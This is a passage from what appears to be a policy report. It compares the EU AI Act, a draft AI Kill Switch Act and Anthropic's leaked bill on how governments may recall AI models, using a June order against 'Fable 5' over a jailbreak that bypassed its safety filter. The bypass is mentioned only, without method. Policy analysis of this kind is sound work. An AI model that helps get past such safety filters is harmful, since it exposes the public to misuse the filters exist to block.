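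The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit for the order and no conditions for switching the model back on. A company that completely fixed the fault would therefore still have no clear right to restart the model.

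A company could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. It would get notice and an opportunity for a hearing before any penalty. Even at $20 million a day, the penalties would take more than a year to reach the €9 billion that Alphabet could face in Europe.

### Anthropic's framework and the leaked bill

Anthropic proposed its own policy, the Advanced AI Framework, in June 2026. After the order, the company still supported letting the government block unsafe models, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

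The confidential bill that Politico published on 16 October appears to set a higher bar. The government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators of AI models would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough", but that change would not lower the bar for blocking a model.

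The advocates have a point about evaluators. A judge deciding whether a catastrophe is imminent will rely heavily on expert testing. If evaluators are unlicensed and developers can choose their own, a developer can look for a lenient one.

The override could matter for the same reason. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, though neither law lets anyone stop a model. If the override's final wording removed duties like these, the government would have less evidence to bring to court.

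Anthropic has an obvious interest in a strict standard for withdrawing models after losing two of its own on disputed evidence, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong. A judge is harder to pressure than a cabinet secretary, and the same protection would cover OpenAI if a later administration was hostile to it.

| | EU AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's October bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order a withdrawal | The European Commission | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A court, at the government's request |
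| Evidence | Enough to make it "necessary and appropriate" | A covered incident has already happened | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Procedure | An optional dialogue with the developer, then a binding request | Consultation with two other officials, then a proportionate order | The government makes its case to the court |
| Review | A hearing, afterwards if urgent; the Court of Justice for fines | Reconsideration within five days; a federal appeals court | Presumably an appeal |
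| Return | No rule | No rule | Presumably when the court lifts its order |

### The June order under each set of rules

The European Commission could not have used its powers under the EU rules in June because they had not taken effect. If they had, and Amazon had taken its report to the Commission, the text would probably have allowed some action on Fable 5, since "necessary and appropriate" is such a loose standard. But a recall would have been hard to defend as proportionate before anybody had asked Anthropic for a better filter.

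If the normal hearing period of ten working days had started on Friday 12 June, the Commission could have acted on about 26 June, four days before Anthropic announced that its new classifier was ready. Anthropic could have offered the classifier as a binding commitment, and the Commission could have closed the case without a recall. If the Commission had believed that a Chinese-linked group was already using the bypass, it could have invoked urgency and acted at once.

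Any recall would have covered only the EU market, so Americans would have kept access to Fable 5. The Commission would have had even less reason to withdraw Mythos 5, because the bypass made no difference to its vetted users.

Lieu and Moran also present their AI Kill Switch Act as an answer to the June shutdown. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes Commerce's use of export law as awkward and promises to deal with models that have "insufficient guardrails". The draft does not really do that, because Amazon's researchers found the bypass in a test, nobody is known to have died or lost money because of it, and Fable 5 did what a user asked without resisting or deceiving anyone.

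The draft bill lets the Secretary of Homeland Security give orders only after an incident has happened. For an ordinary jailbreak, that would usually mean waiting until an attacker had killed 10 people or done $100 million of damage. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act on a "credible risk of catastrophic harm", but in the draft such a risk matters only for the milder measures that Homeland Security may require companies to prepare.

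Officials could try a looser reading. A model counts as out of control if it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and Anthropic did not intend to help Chinese hackers. If the suspected group had used the bypass, Homeland Security might have called that a covered incident. Much would depend on whether a customer counts as an "operator", which the draft does not define. But this reading would cover almost any misuse of any large model, so the bill's very high threshold would almost disappear.

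Under Anthropic's October bill, the government would very likely have lost on the public evidence, because the flaws in Amazon's report were already known or planted, and weaker models could find them too. Classified evidence that a foreign group was using Fable 5 to prepare an attack on a target such as a power grid might have persuaded a judge, but nobody has shown that officials had any.

Two of the three would probably not have allowed the June order, and the EU rules would have allowed something like it only in an emergency. But a strict new law might not have prevented the order. The Kill Switch draft would not stop Commerce from using export controls again, and officials who could not meet a strict standard would have good reason to look for a law with an easier one. To prevent abuse, Congress would have to limit the use of those other laws too.

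### A high bar or a low one

A high standard of proof could increase expected harm by delaying a recall. In the invented example from the start of the report, suspending a model does less harm than leaving it on once the chance of a universal bypass passes 3.4%. Suppose a judge requires at least a 50% chance, but the evidence supports only 20%. Leaving the model on would do about 62 units of expected harm a week, against 12 for a recall, so each week spent waiting for better evidence would add about 50 units. If the bypass is actually narrow, a mistaken recall does only about 10 units more harm a week than leaving the model on.

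That comparison favours a low threshold, but it assumes that officials are honestly trying to reduce harm. Every public model has jailbreaks, so an official who may act on a 3.4% suspicion can nearly always find grounds to act. Officials could then use the power as a threat without ever withdrawing a model. A company in a contract dispute with the Pentagon, as Anthropic was, would have to wonder whether the next bypass report would lead the government to withdraw the company's best model.

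Perez describes how railways faced a version of this problem. If any passenger could stop a train anywhere, some would do it as a prank, and others would stop it in a tunnel where nobody could get out safely. On current British carriages, the alarm applies the brakes only at a platform. Between stations, a passenger can still raise the alarm on almost no evidence, but it only alerts the driver, who judges where to stop.

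The alarm design works only if passengers can tell that somebody has heard them. In 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled London Underground carriage pulled the alarm, and some climbed out onto the track when they saw no response. An AI company that gets no reply after reporting a bypass may likewise go straight to a cabinet secretary next time.

A law can also require different levels of evidence at different times. Perez proposes emergency orders that state their reasons, limit the disruption to other users, and expire after a short period unless officials justify them again. Each order would also have to specify the conditions for resuming service and who could certify that the company had met them. Perez meant these orders mainly for companies that run computing infrastructure, but the same rules would suit a recall. If officials could suspend a model for a week on weak evidence but needed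 strong evidence to extend the suspension, a mistaken or malicious order would cause about 10 units of harm in the invented example, compared with 26 for an 18-day shutdown.

Officials can get around an expiry date by issuing the same order again. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the halt as too broad, and the department then withdrew it and issued a second order with the same effect. An appeals court later decided that this was not contempt, because the first ruling had covered only the first order. Drilling rigs had left the Gulf of Mexico by then, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A rule for renewing orders against AI models would need to require new evidence, or a company could win in court and still have its model withdrawn for months.

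Going to a judge need not be slow. American courts have granted emergency orders against networks of hijacked computers, and Perez notes that much of the delay in such cases comes from detecting the threat and working out how to interrupt it. In June, officials had Amazon's report on Thursday night and sent their letter late on Friday afternoon. A judge could have read the report in private in that time, and would probably have asked whether anybody had tried the technique on another model.
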